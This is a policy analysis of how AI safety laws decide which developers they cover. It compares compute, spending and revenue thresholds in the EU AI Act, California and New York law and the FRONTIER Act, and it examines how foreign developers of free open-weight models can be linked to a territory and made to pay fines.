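Training a model takes weeks or months of running chips, and someone has to pay for the chips, staff and data. Compute and spending are therefore large even for a developer that gives its model away, has no revenue and doesn't know who downloaded the weights.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that compute suits a coverage test because nobody can train a model without it, developers can estimate it in advance, and outsiders can check it afterward. Like Bommasani and colleagues, the article recommends compute only as a first filter, because the number of operations doesn't show how harmful a model is.

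### The arithmetic for three open models

The rule of thumb for training compute is to multiply the number of weights in use by the number of training tokens, then by six, because training takes about six operations per weight for each token. Making a prediction takes about two of these, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the weight takes about four.

DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is:

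6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

An official who used all 671 billion weights would get 6.0 × 10²⁵, which is 18 times too high and would wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

In February 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5, one of the strongest open-weight models at the time. Z.ai says the model uses 40 billion weights for each token and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. The table compares both models with Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its weights for every token.

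| Model | Weights in use | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Share of EU threshold (10²⁵) | Share of US threshold (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 380% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% | 3% |
| GLM-5 (February 2026) | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 68% | 7% |

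None of the three reaches the American threshold. GLM-5 is far more capable than Llama 3.1 405B but, on this estimate, took less than a fifth of the compute to train, so the EU presumes systemic risk for Llama 3.1 405B but not for GLM-5.

This is partly because newer models use only some of their weights at a time. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn's *Beyond FLOPs* describes this design and several others that need fewer operations. One of them, Google DeepMind's Griffin, performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. If that continued for three years, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below even the EU threshold.

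According to the same article, compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, so the tenfold gap between the two thresholds represents only about a year and a half of growth. Neither threshold has much scientific support. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note that the EU and the US chose different thresholds without explaining why. Ball and Ramakrishnan found no research showing that models above 10²⁶ are especially likely to be dangerous. SB 1047's threshold was meant to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

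A lower threshold covers more open models but also more small companies. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the venture investor David Sacks criticized a draft federal bill in October 2026 for setting the threshold at 10²⁵. He attributed the bill to Anthropic and expects it to cover most of Silicon Valley eventually. If the draft follows Anthropic's published proposal, a developer must also meet a revenue or spending test, which few start-ups would. Sacks's criticism would be fair if the law had no other condition.

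Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also worry that developers will stop training just below a threshold and so release worse models. This seems unlikely at 10²⁶, because compliance costs little compared with training.

### What counts as training

There is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most estimates include only the final run of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material that a model produces). SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major changes, but don't mention synthetic data.

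Reinforcement learning has made these differences more important. In this stage, the model attempts many tasks, and training reinforces whatever led to success. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that pretraining once took about 99 percent of a model's training compute. By mid-2025, observers estimated that the later stages took 10 to 20 percent, and many expected that share to grow.

Suppose a developer has a model like GLM-5 write 30 trillion tokens of attempted solutions. At two operations per token for each weight in use, this takes 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer then trains the model on the best 5 trillion tokens, which takes another 1.2 × 10²⁴. With pretraining, the total is 1.04 × 10²⁵, just above the EU threshold. Without the attempts, the total would be 8.0 × 10²⁴, below the threshold. The AI Act probably includes the attempts, because it counts all activities intended to improve the model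 before release.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting everything technical that a developer does to produce a model. This includes distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the output of a stronger "teacher". The student can become very capable with little compute of its own, so the paper proposes adding the compute used for the teacher.

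The American laws only partly deal with distillation. Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, keeps it private, and uses it to make a free student model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer is a frontier developer because of the teacher. But if only the student's own training counts, the student is not a frontier model, and SB 53 does not require a report when the developer releases it.

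Whether failed and abandoned runs are counted can also change the result. Suppose a laboratory trains four versions of a model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP each and publishes the best one. Casper and colleagues would count all four, or 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, recommends leaving out discarded versions, which gives 4 × 10²⁵. The higher figure better reflects the laboratory's resources, but the lower one is probably a better guide to what the published model can do, although choosing the best of four improves that model somewhat.

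Ball and Ramakrishnan raise two more problems that will become harder as AI advances. If a model keeps learning after its release, counting all the compute it uses to learn could eventually bring ordinary models above the threshold. If a covered model discovers a much more efficient design, a new model that uses the design might fall below the threshold even though the covered model made its abilities possible.

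### Computing done when the model answers

Many models perform better if they can work on a question for longer, which adds to the compute used for each answer but not to training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the main compute thresholds don't count this extra compute. In the paper's example, a model that answers immediately would need 10²⁶ FLOP of training to gain a certain ability, but a model trained with only 10²⁴ FLOP might have the same ability if it used enough extra compute for each answer.

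The developer of a hosted model can limit how long the model runs on each question. With open weights, the people who run the model set that limit, and some of them can afford much more computing than the developer used in its own tests. They can also run dozens of small models together. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that such a group isn't necessarily less dangerous than one large model just because each small model took less compute to train.

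Counting the computing used to answer queries toward the threshold wouldn't work well. The total would depend mostly on the model's popularity, and the developer of an open model wouldn't know that total. A law could instead require developers to test their models with generous amounts of computing per answer.

### Adapting someone else's open model

Most companies that work with open weights start from a finished model. Suppose a start-up downloads a free model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and adds 10²⁴ FLOP of its own training. The rules give different answers on whether the start-up is now a developer with duties:

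- Under the European Commission's guidelines it is not a new provider, because it added less than one-third of the original compute, or 10²⁶ FLOP.
- SB 1047 would have treated the result as a version of the original model, because the start-up added less than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
- Casper and colleagues would count only the start-up's own 10²⁴ FLOP, since anyone can get the original for free.
- The FRONTIER Act is unclear. It adds the original training to later changes, so the adapted model is above 10²⁶, but it doesn't say clearly whether the start-up must have used that much compute itself.

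If a company could meet the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold without using that much compute itself, the Act could require every company that fine-tunes a free frontier model to publish reports on it. A drafter can avoid this by specifying whose compute counts.

Ignoring free models creates a loophole, though. A developer could publish a half-trained model, download it again and claim that the first half of its training was a free public resource. Casper and colleagues suggest closing it by counting anything the same developer released in, for example, the six months before the new project began.

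### From operations to dollars

Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for compute and cost, with a developer covered if it meets either one. The two measures can diverge because data written by people is expensive but takes no compute, while data written by models is cheap but takes a lot of compute. Each measure can also help verify the other. For example, a developer that buys another company's model output may not know how much compute it took, but it has an invoice showing the price.

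DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million hours of chip use at $2 an hour. At the same cost per operation, training a model using 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $170 million.

Casper and colleagues call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 misleading because V3 also learned from R1, a teacher model whose cost was not included. That omission may be small, since DeepSeek later reported spending only about $294,000 to train R1 from V3's base model. But the figure also left out earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek acknowledged. It also left out the cost of buying the chips, which were part of a much larger collection. A test based on a developer's total spending would include these costs.

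### New York's original test

New York's RAISE Act originally defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $5 million on compute for at least one frontier model and more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, a frontier model was one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of compute, or one distilled from such a model.

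The $5 million condition mattered only for distilled models, which can cost much less than the $100 million threshold for an ordinary frontier model. A developer with a $150 million teacher model and an $8 million student model distilled from it would have had duties for both.

The laboratory that spends $1.2 billion of its investors' money on a free model would have been a large developer under this test if more than $100 million went to compute. The test had no time limit, so spreading the training over several years would not have changed the result. The same laboratory is not a large developer under the revenue threshold that replaced the test in March 2026.

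### The case for a $1 billion annual threshold

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make spending the main test. Their sample language covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. It would not cover a company that spends that much on a narrow system, such as one for processing insurance claims.

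Their main argument is that companies change more slowly than models. In 2025 perhaps five to ten American companies were building frontier systems, and a legislator could name most of them. Keeping up with training methods is much harder, and a compute threshold has to be revised each time the methods change.

They also argue that many risks come from the company rather than from any one model. A developer might fail to protect a secret training method from foreign spies, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Two models that are fairly safe on their own might be dangerous together if one can carry out long tasks unaided and the other can provide instructions for making a biological weapon. Banking law often regulates whole institutions for a similar reason, because a bank's practices can suddenly make a safe product risky, whereas regulators approve medicines one at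 a time because a pill doesn't change after it leaves the factory.

This argument is weaker for open weights, because the files don't change once a developer has published them, and better management at the company can't make the copies safer. The argument still applies to everything the company does before the release, when a law can do the most good.

Counting planned spending lets the law cover new laboratories earlier. A laboratory that raises money in January and plans to spend $1.2 billion by December has duties from the start of the year. But plans are easy to change, so a laboratory could delay these duties by budgeting $990 million, just under the threshold, and raising the budget in November.

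Ball and Ramakrishnan expect few companies to avoid coverage by dividing their spending among subsidiaries, because courts know how to treat related companies as one and there are few frontier developers to watch. They take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities could spread to developers who spend much less than $1 billion. At V3's cost per operation, a developer needs only about a sixth of that amount to train a model above the American compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no good answer for dangerous models built behind the frontier.

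### Ball's version over 36 months

The draft statute that Ball later wrote alone counts spending over the preceding 36 months toward the $1 billion. This lowers the threshold to an average of about $333 million a year, so a laboratory that spends $400 million a year for three years is covered. The draft has no revenue condition.

Ball counts "GAAP-recognized expenditures", meaning spending recognized under generally accepted accounting principles, the standard American rules for company accounts. This spending includes staff, data and contractors for frontier AI research, but not general overhead. The regulator doesn't have to invent new accounting rules, but the existing ones usually spread the cost of equipment over its useful life.

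Suppose a laboratory spends $900 million on chips and $300 million on staff and data in 2027, then spends nothing more. If the chips last five years, its accounts show a chip expense of $180 million a year. Its expenses over three years total $840 million ($300 million plus three times $180 million). If "expenditures" means these expenses, a laboratory that paid out $1.2 billion in one year never reaches the threshold.

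A newly covered developer must publish its safety framework within 120 days, counted only from when its audited accounts first show that it has reached the threshold. If a laboratory reaches the $1 billion threshold in February 2027 and its audited accounts for that year come out at the end of April 2028, the framework is due in late August 2028. A private company with no audited accounts might never have a deadline.

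### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The FRONTIER Act classifies developers by compute, revenue and spending. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The two higher tiers are based on total revenue and spending over the preceding 36 months, including those of affiliates. The table combines the definitions in the U.S. House bill with the summary of duties from Lori Trahan's office.

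| Tier | Gross revenue | AI development spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model, including risk assessments; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register with the government |
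| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Let a licensed outside organization continually assess how well it controls catastrophic risk |

Developers in the higher tiers also have the duties of the tiers below.

The bill defines "AI-related development expenditures" as amounts "paid or incurred" that are attributable to developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI. A cost counts the same whether the accounts show it immediately or spread it over several years, so a laboratory that buys $900 million of chips for training would reach the threshold in the first year.

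Under the bill, both totals are also recalculated on the first day of every month. A developer whose spending and revenue are both high enough by mid-May becomes large on June 1. After the law's first year in force, such a developer has 90 days, until August 30, to publish its framework. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer that passes the revenue threshold in May doesn't become large until the following January.

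### How "and" lets a free developer escape

A developer counts as large only if it meets both the spending and revenue conditions. A laboratory that spends $1.2 billion meets the spending condition, but if it earns nothing, it remains in the lowest tier.

The lowest tier would require more than the basic duties in the state laws. The laboratory would have to publish risk assessments with its model. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the model's release if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But the laboratory would not need a safety framework, an auditor or registration.

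The next table applies the four spending tests to three laboratories with no revenue and no affiliates. Each has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP and spent more than $100 million on that compute.

| Test for a large developer | Spends $1.2 billion in one year | Spends $400 million a year for three years | Spends $300 million once |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's original test | Covered | Covered | Covered |
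| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Ball's draft | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The summary from Trahan's office doesn't explain why the bill requires developers to meet both the spending and revenue conditions. The revenue condition may be meant to protect research institutes and young companies, but any developer it exempts has already spent at least $1 billion and can therefore afford a framework.

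The revenue condition is easy to meet, since $50 million over three years is less than $17 million a year. Based on reported figures, DeepSeek would have met both the revenue and development spending conditions by August 2026 if most of its roughly $1.8 billion in infrastructure spending since January 2025 was for development. It would also need to have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. If its revenue had stayed at the 2025 level, it would have remained in the lowest tier.

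Interest earned on investors' money could also determine whether the bill covers a developer, because this bill doesn't define gross revenues either. Removing the revenue condition, as Ball did, would avoid the problem.

### Where the bill stands

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) was introduced on July 23, 2026 (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). In August, Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, was pressing for a committee to amend and vote on the bill in September, and he wanted to add rules on keeping models contained (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). As of September 17, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

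On November 19 Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, Targeted News Service reports, so the July thresholds may change. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 has to start again in the next one. Democrats will then control both chambers, having won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That will put Trahan, a Democrat, in the majority and Obernolte, a Republican, in the minority.

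### Checking the compute figure

Anyone who downloads an open model can count its weights, but only the developer knows how many tokens it was trained on. Still, a model that uses 40 billion weights for each token would need more than 400 trillion training tokens, about 15 times as many as GLM-5, to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in pretraining. If its developer reports a total below that threshold, the claim is plausible unless the developer also did a huge amount of reinforcement learning.

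A regulator with access to records can also calculate compute from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. DeepSeek's 2.8 million chip-hours are about 10¹⁰ seconds. Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by that gives 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, about a third of the chip's top speed at ordinary 16-bit precision. That rate is believable for a large training run, so the two figures support each other. If invoices showed 28 million chip-hours instead, the regulator should ask how the developer used the other 25 million.

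When a developer rents chips from a cloud company, that company has its own records. Ansari cites proposals for cloud companies to keep and verify such records for regulators. A developer that owns its chips has purchase records and electricity bills, but a regulator may not be able to get them if the data center is abroad.

### Subsidized chips and borrowed computing

Spending is easier to understate than compute, because two developers can pay very different prices for the same work. Suppose the laboratory spends $800 million of its $1.2 billion on computing and $400 million on staff and data. The table shows how much it would pay if someone else helped with the computing.

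| How it gets the computing | Computing cost | Total spending | At least $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the market price | $800 million | $1.2 billion | Yes |
| Pays half, with a state subsidy | $400 million | $800 million | No |
| Borrows it free from a public computing center | $0 | $400 million | No |
| Gives a cloud company shares worth $800 million | $800 million in shares | $1.2 billion | Probably |

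Training the model takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in every row. Shares given in exchange for services probably count as spending because American accounting rules normally treat them as an expense, although a developer could argue that it hasn't "paid or incurred" anything under the FRONTIER Act.

Chipmakers can get their own chips for less than other developers pay, even without a subsidy. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75 percent, so a chip that it sells for $40,000 costs it about $10,000 to make. This hardly affects whether a law based on development spending would cover Nvidia, which spends a great deal anyway, but it could affect whether the law covers a smaller chipmaker with its own laboratory.

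SB 1047 had a good solution. It would have valued training compute at the average market price of cloud computing when training began, whatever the developer paid. All four versions of the laboratory would then have the same compute cost. A spending test could value compute this way and count actual payments for everything else.

### Staff, safety work and foreign accounts

Salaries are a large part of development spending, but the rules differ on whether to count them. Casper and colleagues leave human labor out of their definition of development, which makes sense for measuring one model but not for finding rich developers. Ball includes labor. The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention staff, but a researcher's salary is clearly an amount paid for AI development. It is less clear whether pay in shares is too. If a developer gives 400 researchers $1 million each in cash and $3 million each in shares,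 it has spent $400 million or $1.6 billion on them, depending on whether the shares count.

Shared costs raise a similar problem. Suppose a company spends $500 million on a data center and uses 60 percent of it for frontier research and the rest to answer customers' questions. Ball counts costs "predominantly attributable" to frontier research, so the whole $500 million might count. If research used only 40 percent, none of it might count. The FRONTIER Act seems to count only the share used for development, which would be $300 million in the first case and $200 million in the second. This is fairer, but unless somebody checks, the company decides how to divide the cost.

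The FRONTIER Act also counts money spent on security and evaluation, so a developer just below $1 billion could come to count as large by testing its model more thoroughly. Casper and colleagues would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the law doesn't discourage it. The exemption would give developers a reason to label ordinary research as safety work, and Casper and colleagues concede that the two are hard to separate. At a threshold of $1 billion, it is probably simpler to count everything and accept that safety spending will push a few developers over it.

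American companies generally record research and development as an expense at once, while international and Chinese accounting rules let companies spread some development costs over several years. A Chinese laboratory could therefore show lower expenses than an American one that spent the same amount. The FRONTIER Act's definition removes this difference because it applies regardless of how the accounts treat a payment. Ball's reference to GAAP leaves it unclear whether a foreign developer has to prepare a second set of accounts.

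Even good company accounts rarely list AI spending separately. Meta reported $43.9 billion in research and development spending for 2024, which includes work on headsets and ordinary software. Frontier AI needs to be only 2.3 percent of that total to reach $1 billion, so the lack of detail doesn't matter for Meta. It would matter for a company that reported $1.5 billion in total research spending and said $900 million of it went to AI.

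Casper and colleagues propose itemized reports that give reasons for each estimate and exemption and that outsiders can audit. A law should require these reports from every developer above the compute threshold. If it required them only from large developers, a company that had wrongly decided it was small would never file one.

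## Linking a developer to a territory where it sells nothing

Thresholds determine whether a developer is important enough for a law to cover. Authorities can tax or regulate a company only if it also has a link to their territory, called a nexus. Sales usually provide that link, but a developer that posts its model's weights for free on a foreign website may have no customers, office or staff in most of the places where people use the model.

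Tax authorities faced this problem first. Under most tax treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a permanent establishment there, such as an office or a factory. Search engines, online shops and social networks can earn money from a country's residents without one, as the British research group TaxWatch (2025) explains. The UK and around 30 other countries have responded with digital services taxes, which apply to revenue from local users wherever the company records it.

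### The French and British digital services taxes

The table compares the French tax in *LOI no 2019-759 du 24 juillet 2019* with the British tax as first enacted in the *Finance Act 2020*.

| | France | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Taxable services | Platforms that connect users; advertising targeted with users' data | Social media, search engines, online marketplaces and related advertising |
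| Worldwide revenue from these services | More than €750 million | More than £500 million |
| Domestic revenue from these services | More than €25 million | More than £25 million |
| Rate | 3% of domestic revenue | 2% of domestic revenue above £25 million |

A company must exceed both revenue thresholds, and both countries count the whole group's revenue. The first threshold spares small companies, and the second links the company to the country. The French law applies to companies wherever they are established, and the British tax can apply to a business with no UK company or permanent establishment, according to the law firm Katten. In a 2019 impact study for the Assemblée nationale, the French government called this an original way of linking companies to a territory.

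Both laws consider users only to work out the territory's share of a company's revenue. Suppose a social network collects €1 billion a year in fees from its users, and 10 percent of the accounts in use were opened in France. Its French revenue is €100 million, so it owes €3 million. If the network charged nothing and sold no advertising, it would owe nothing, even with 20 million French users.

The UK goes further in sparing companies that make little profit. A group with £100 million in British revenue normally owes 2 percent of £75 million, or £1.5 million. But it can choose a calculation based on its profit margin instead, which leaves it owing nothing on any type of service that makes a loss.

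Neither law was written with AI in mind. The French tax probably doesn't cover a chatbot funded only by subscriptions, because it excludes services that mainly supply digital content. The British tax wouldn't cover it either, unless the chatbot counted as a search engine, a term the act barely defines. A developer whose chatbot carries targeted advertising is more likely to owe the French tax once its revenue is high enough.

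The two countries also locate users differently. France counts people whose device is in France, which a company may establish from its IP address. According to BOFiP, the French tax authority's guidance, a company can combine several indicators, including a person's usual home, but can never use nationality. The UK counts people who can reasonably be assumed to be normally in the UK. If a Londoner on holiday in Paris sees a targeted advertisement on a social network, both countries could tax the revenue from it. An AI law that counts local users has to make the same choice, though double counting matters less when no tax depends on it.

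Both taxes were still in force in late 2026. The French one raised €756 million in 2024, according to the Tax Foundation, an American research group. On October 27, 2026, French deputies rejected two proposals to raise the rate to 15 percent (Musset, *Les géants du numérique ne seront pas davantage taxés*, 2026). The 2027 budget was still under negotiation a month later (Public Sénat, *Budget : que contient la partie recettes adoptée par le Sénat ?*, 2026).

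Bloomberg Law's *UK Studies Global Deal on Digital Taxes by 2027 Amid OECD Delays* (2025) reports that the British tax raised more than £800 million in 2024–25 and that the government aimed to replace it with a global agreement by 2027. HM Treasury (2025) calls the tax an interim measure. But the United States announced in early 2025 that it would leave the negotiations.

In June 2026 President Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax on American companies (Xinhua, *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax*, 2026). In August the US was still pressing the UK to scrap its tax (The Spectator Australia, *Will Britain back down on the digital services tax?*, 2026). The British and French laws don't mention nationality, but most of the companies above their thresholds are American. An AI law that mainly covered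 foreign developers could cause a similar dispute, even if its wording were neutral.

### Rules that count users

In 2018 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have created a nexus without any revenue. A company would have had a "significant digital presence" in an EU country if, in one tax year, its digital services there met any one of these conditions:

- more than €7 million in revenue
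- more than 100,000 users
- more than 3,000 contracts with business users.

The totals would have included associated companies, and users would have been counted in the country where they used their devices. A free service with 100,001 users in Germany would have had a taxable presence there. The threshold of 100,000 users was the same in every country, so it represented about 0.1 percent of Germany's population but more than a sixth of Malta's. A drafter could avoid this disparity by using a percentage of the population, as the EU did for the threshold in its Digital Services Act.

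The proposal never became law because EU tax laws need the consent of every member state, and the governments did not agree. Even if it had passed, it would not have applied to companies from countries whose tax treaties lacked a similar rule, which would have excluded most American companies at first.

India did adopt such a rule. A foreign company has a "significant economic presence" there if it receives more than 20 million rupees a year (roughly $200,000) from transactions with people in India, or if it systematically seeks business from or interacts with at least 300,000 users there. Parliament created the concept in 2018, and the tax authorities set these thresholds in 2021. The new Income-tax Act, which took effect in April 2026, kept it.

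The first part of the Indian rule expressly includes downloads of data and software, which could cover model weights. But it counts payments, so free downloads don't count, however many there are. The second part requires no payments and is much closer to what an AI law needs. Its threshold is also very low, at about 0.02 percent of India's population of more than 1.4 billion.

The rule has limited effect because India's tax treaties protect companies based in most large economies unless they have a permanent establishment in India. India can also tax only the income attributable to a company's activities there. A free service with 300,000 Indian users and no income has a nexus with India, but India has nothing to tax. A lack of income would not limit an AI law in this way, because a developer can publish a safety framework without any income. The number of users is therefore a better basis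 for nexus in a safety law than in a tax law.

French deputies briefly backed a tax that linked companies to France in another way, by the volume of data they send to people there. On October 30, 2026, the deputies approved a rate of €0.055 per gigabyte, with telecom operators measuring the data, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Les députés votent une taxe sur les gigaoctets*. The vote was 11 to 10. *Taxe au gigaoctet* (Musset, 2026) reports that the tax was dropped days later, when deputies rejected the whole revenue part of the budget.

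Data volume would be a poor measure of how much people use AI. The tax on a 60-gigabyte download of model weights would be €3.30, the same as on 12 million chatbot answers of 5 kilobytes each. A model library, not the developer, also usually sends those weights. And because the tax was capped at a set percentage of turnover, a sender with no turnover would have paid nothing.

### Italy's VAT claim against Meta

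Italian tax officials argue that people who open a free Facebook or Instagram account give Meta their personal data in exchange for it. On this view, each account is a barter transaction on which Meta owes value-added tax (VAT), even though no money changes hands between Meta and the user.

In March 2025 Italy demanded €887.6 million in VAT from Meta for 2015 to 2021, and smaller amounts from LinkedIn and X. At Italy's standard VAT rate of 22 percent, the claim against Meta implies that its user accounts were worth about €4 billion, or €576 million a year. If Meta had 35 million Italian users, that would be about €16.50 per user per year.

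The argument for the claim is that nobody can open an account without accepting terms that let Meta use their data, and Meta uses those data to sell advertising. EU law already accepts part of this reasoning, since the Product Liability Directive can treat software supplied in exchange for personal data as commercial.

The argument against charging VAT on free access is that VAT requires a direct link between a service and a payment. The EU's Court of Justice decided in 1994 that a street musician owed no VAT on coins from passers-by, because they had not agreed to pay and could give whatever they liked. Meta similarly provides the same service to someone who posts every day and someone who never posts, so it is hard to say what price either of them paid. Meta disputes that free access to its platforms should be subject to VAT.

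The three companies appealed to Italy's tax courts in July 2025. Italian officials also planned to consult the EU's VAT Committee, a group of national experts whose opinions are not binding.

Even if Italy wins, the theory will apply to only some free AI models. The host of a free chatbot that requires an account and uses conversations for training or advertising is in much the same position as Meta. With 400,000 Italian accounts worth €16.50 each, it would have €6.6 million in deemed sales. This could establish a nexus, but it falls far short of a $500 million revenue threshold. A developer that lets people download its weights without registering receives no data, so there is no exchange to tax.

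### Territorial clauses in AI laws

AI laws mostly cover developers based on where they make their models available or where the models run, so no sale is needed. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York's RAISE Act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated wholly or partly in the state, while California's SB 53 has no express territorial limit.

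New York's clause could cover a developer because of what an unrelated company does. If that company downloads a model and runs it in a data center in Buffalo, the model is operating in New York, though its developer may not know. The developer may also have deployed the model in New York just by letting people there download it.

The US Constitution limits when a state's courts can hear a case against a company based elsewhere. In 2011 the Supreme Court decided that New Jersey's courts could not hear a case against a British manufacturer whose machine had injured a worker there. The company had sold its machines through an independent American distributor and had not targeted New Jersey. A foreign laboratory whose model reaches New Yorkers through other companies' apps could make the same argument. The argument would be weaker if the laboratory had advertised in New York or helped a company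 there install the model.

A federal law would have a stronger basis, since the Supreme Court decided in 2025 that the Constitution does not limit federal courts in the same way as state courts. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, covers developers "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" and defines deployment as making a model available to a third party in such commerce. Foreign commerce normally means trade between the United States and another country. Free weights that Americans download from abroad probably qualify, because courts interpret commerce broadly. But the Supreme Court held in a 2010 securities case that a general mention of foreign commerce does not make a law apply to conduct abroad. The bill would be clearer if it expressly covered foreign developers whose models are available to people in the United States.

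The same phrase creates a more serious problem in the bill's spending test, which counts only amounts "paid or incurred in interstate or foreign commerce". Suppose a foreign laboratory spends $1.2 billion, of which $700 million goes to an American chip company and $500 million to staff, electricity and data in its own country. It could argue that only the $700 million counts, which would put it below the $1 billion threshold for a large frontier developer. An American laboratory with the same costs would probably have to count nearly everything. Deleting the phrase from the definition of spending would remove this advantage.

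The EU's AI Act applies to providers that place models on the EU market, wherever the providers are based. Uploading weights to a public repository can count as placing a model on that market, so a provider can be covered without having an EU customer or office.

### A foreign laboratory with 400,000 local users

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP using investors' money and uploads the weights to a library based in a second country. The laboratory has no revenue anywhere. It has no office, assets or customers in a third territory, but companies there build the model into their apps, which have 400,000 local users. The table shows whether the laboratory would have a nexus with the third territory under each rule if that rule applied there.

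| Rule | What creates the link | Nexus? |
|---|---|---|
| French and British digital services taxes | Domestic revenue | No |
| EU's 2018 proposal | Revenue, users or business contracts of the company's own services | No |
| India's significant economic presence | Payments, or users whom the company approaches or interacts with | Probably not |
| New York's RAISE Act | The model is deployed or operates in the state | Probably, but a court may lack jurisdiction |
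| FRONTIER Act | The developer operates in interstate or foreign commerce | Probably |
| EU AI Act | The model is available in the EU | Yes |

The apps have enough users to create a nexus under both user-based tax rules, with four times the EU's proposed threshold and well above India's. The laboratory has no nexus under either rule because those people use the apps rather than a service of its own.

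The three AI laws have the opposite weakness, because they set no minimum number of users. New York's clause would apply in the same way if four people in the state used the model instead of 400,000. Having no minimum suits a law on catastrophic risk, but it is harder to defend for duties that exist because many people depend on a model. For those duties, a drafter could set a minimum number of local users, counting people who reach the model through other companies.

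The companies that run the model would have to report that number, as Röttger and colleagues propose. A fair rule would start the developer's duties only after the regulator had told the developer the total. Duties that must be met before release would still need to depend on compute or spending.

### Collecting from a developer with no local assets

A nexus gives a regulator the right to fine a developer but not the means to collect the fine. Courts generally refuse to enforce another country's taxes and penalties. Tax authorities have reduced this problem through treaties under which they collect debts for one another, but AI regulators have no comparable treaties.

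The case of Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from online photographs, shows that a fine can achieve little. France's data protection authority fined the company €20 million in 2022, though Clearview said it had no office or customers in the EU. In 2023 the authority fined it another €5.2 million because it had not shown that it was complying.

The French tax law requires most companies based outside the EU to appoint a representative in France who promises to pay the tax if the company does not. Tax officials can also calculate the tax themselves if a company doesn't properly answer their questions about it. They must first give the company at least two months to answer, then send a formal notice giving it another 30 days. An AI regulator could use the same procedure to estimate the compute or spending of a developer that refuses to disclose them.

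The AI Act also requires many foreign providers to appoint a representative, and South Korea's AI law has a similar rule for some foreign companies. But a representative under the AI Act only keeps documents and answers the authorities' questions, and does not promise to pay fines. If the representative had to guarantee a fine of up to €15 million, it would probably demand a large deposit, which a nonprofit might not be able to afford. A laboratory that ignores the law can also decline to appoint anyone.

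New York's main penalty for failing to register is small for a rich company. A large developer that operates in the state without filing its ownership details can be fined $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus its unpaid share of the regulator's costs. The laboratory in the example would not face this penalty, because it has no revenue and so does not count as large.

A regulator may have more power over a developer whose affiliate has local assets. Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X in August 2024, after the company closed its Brazilian office and failed to name a legal representative. The court also collected part of X's fines from the accounts of Starlink, another company controlled by Elon Musk. X named a representative and paid the rest, and Brazilians regained access in October. Taking money from an affiliate is legally controversial, and the laboratory in the example has no such affiliate.

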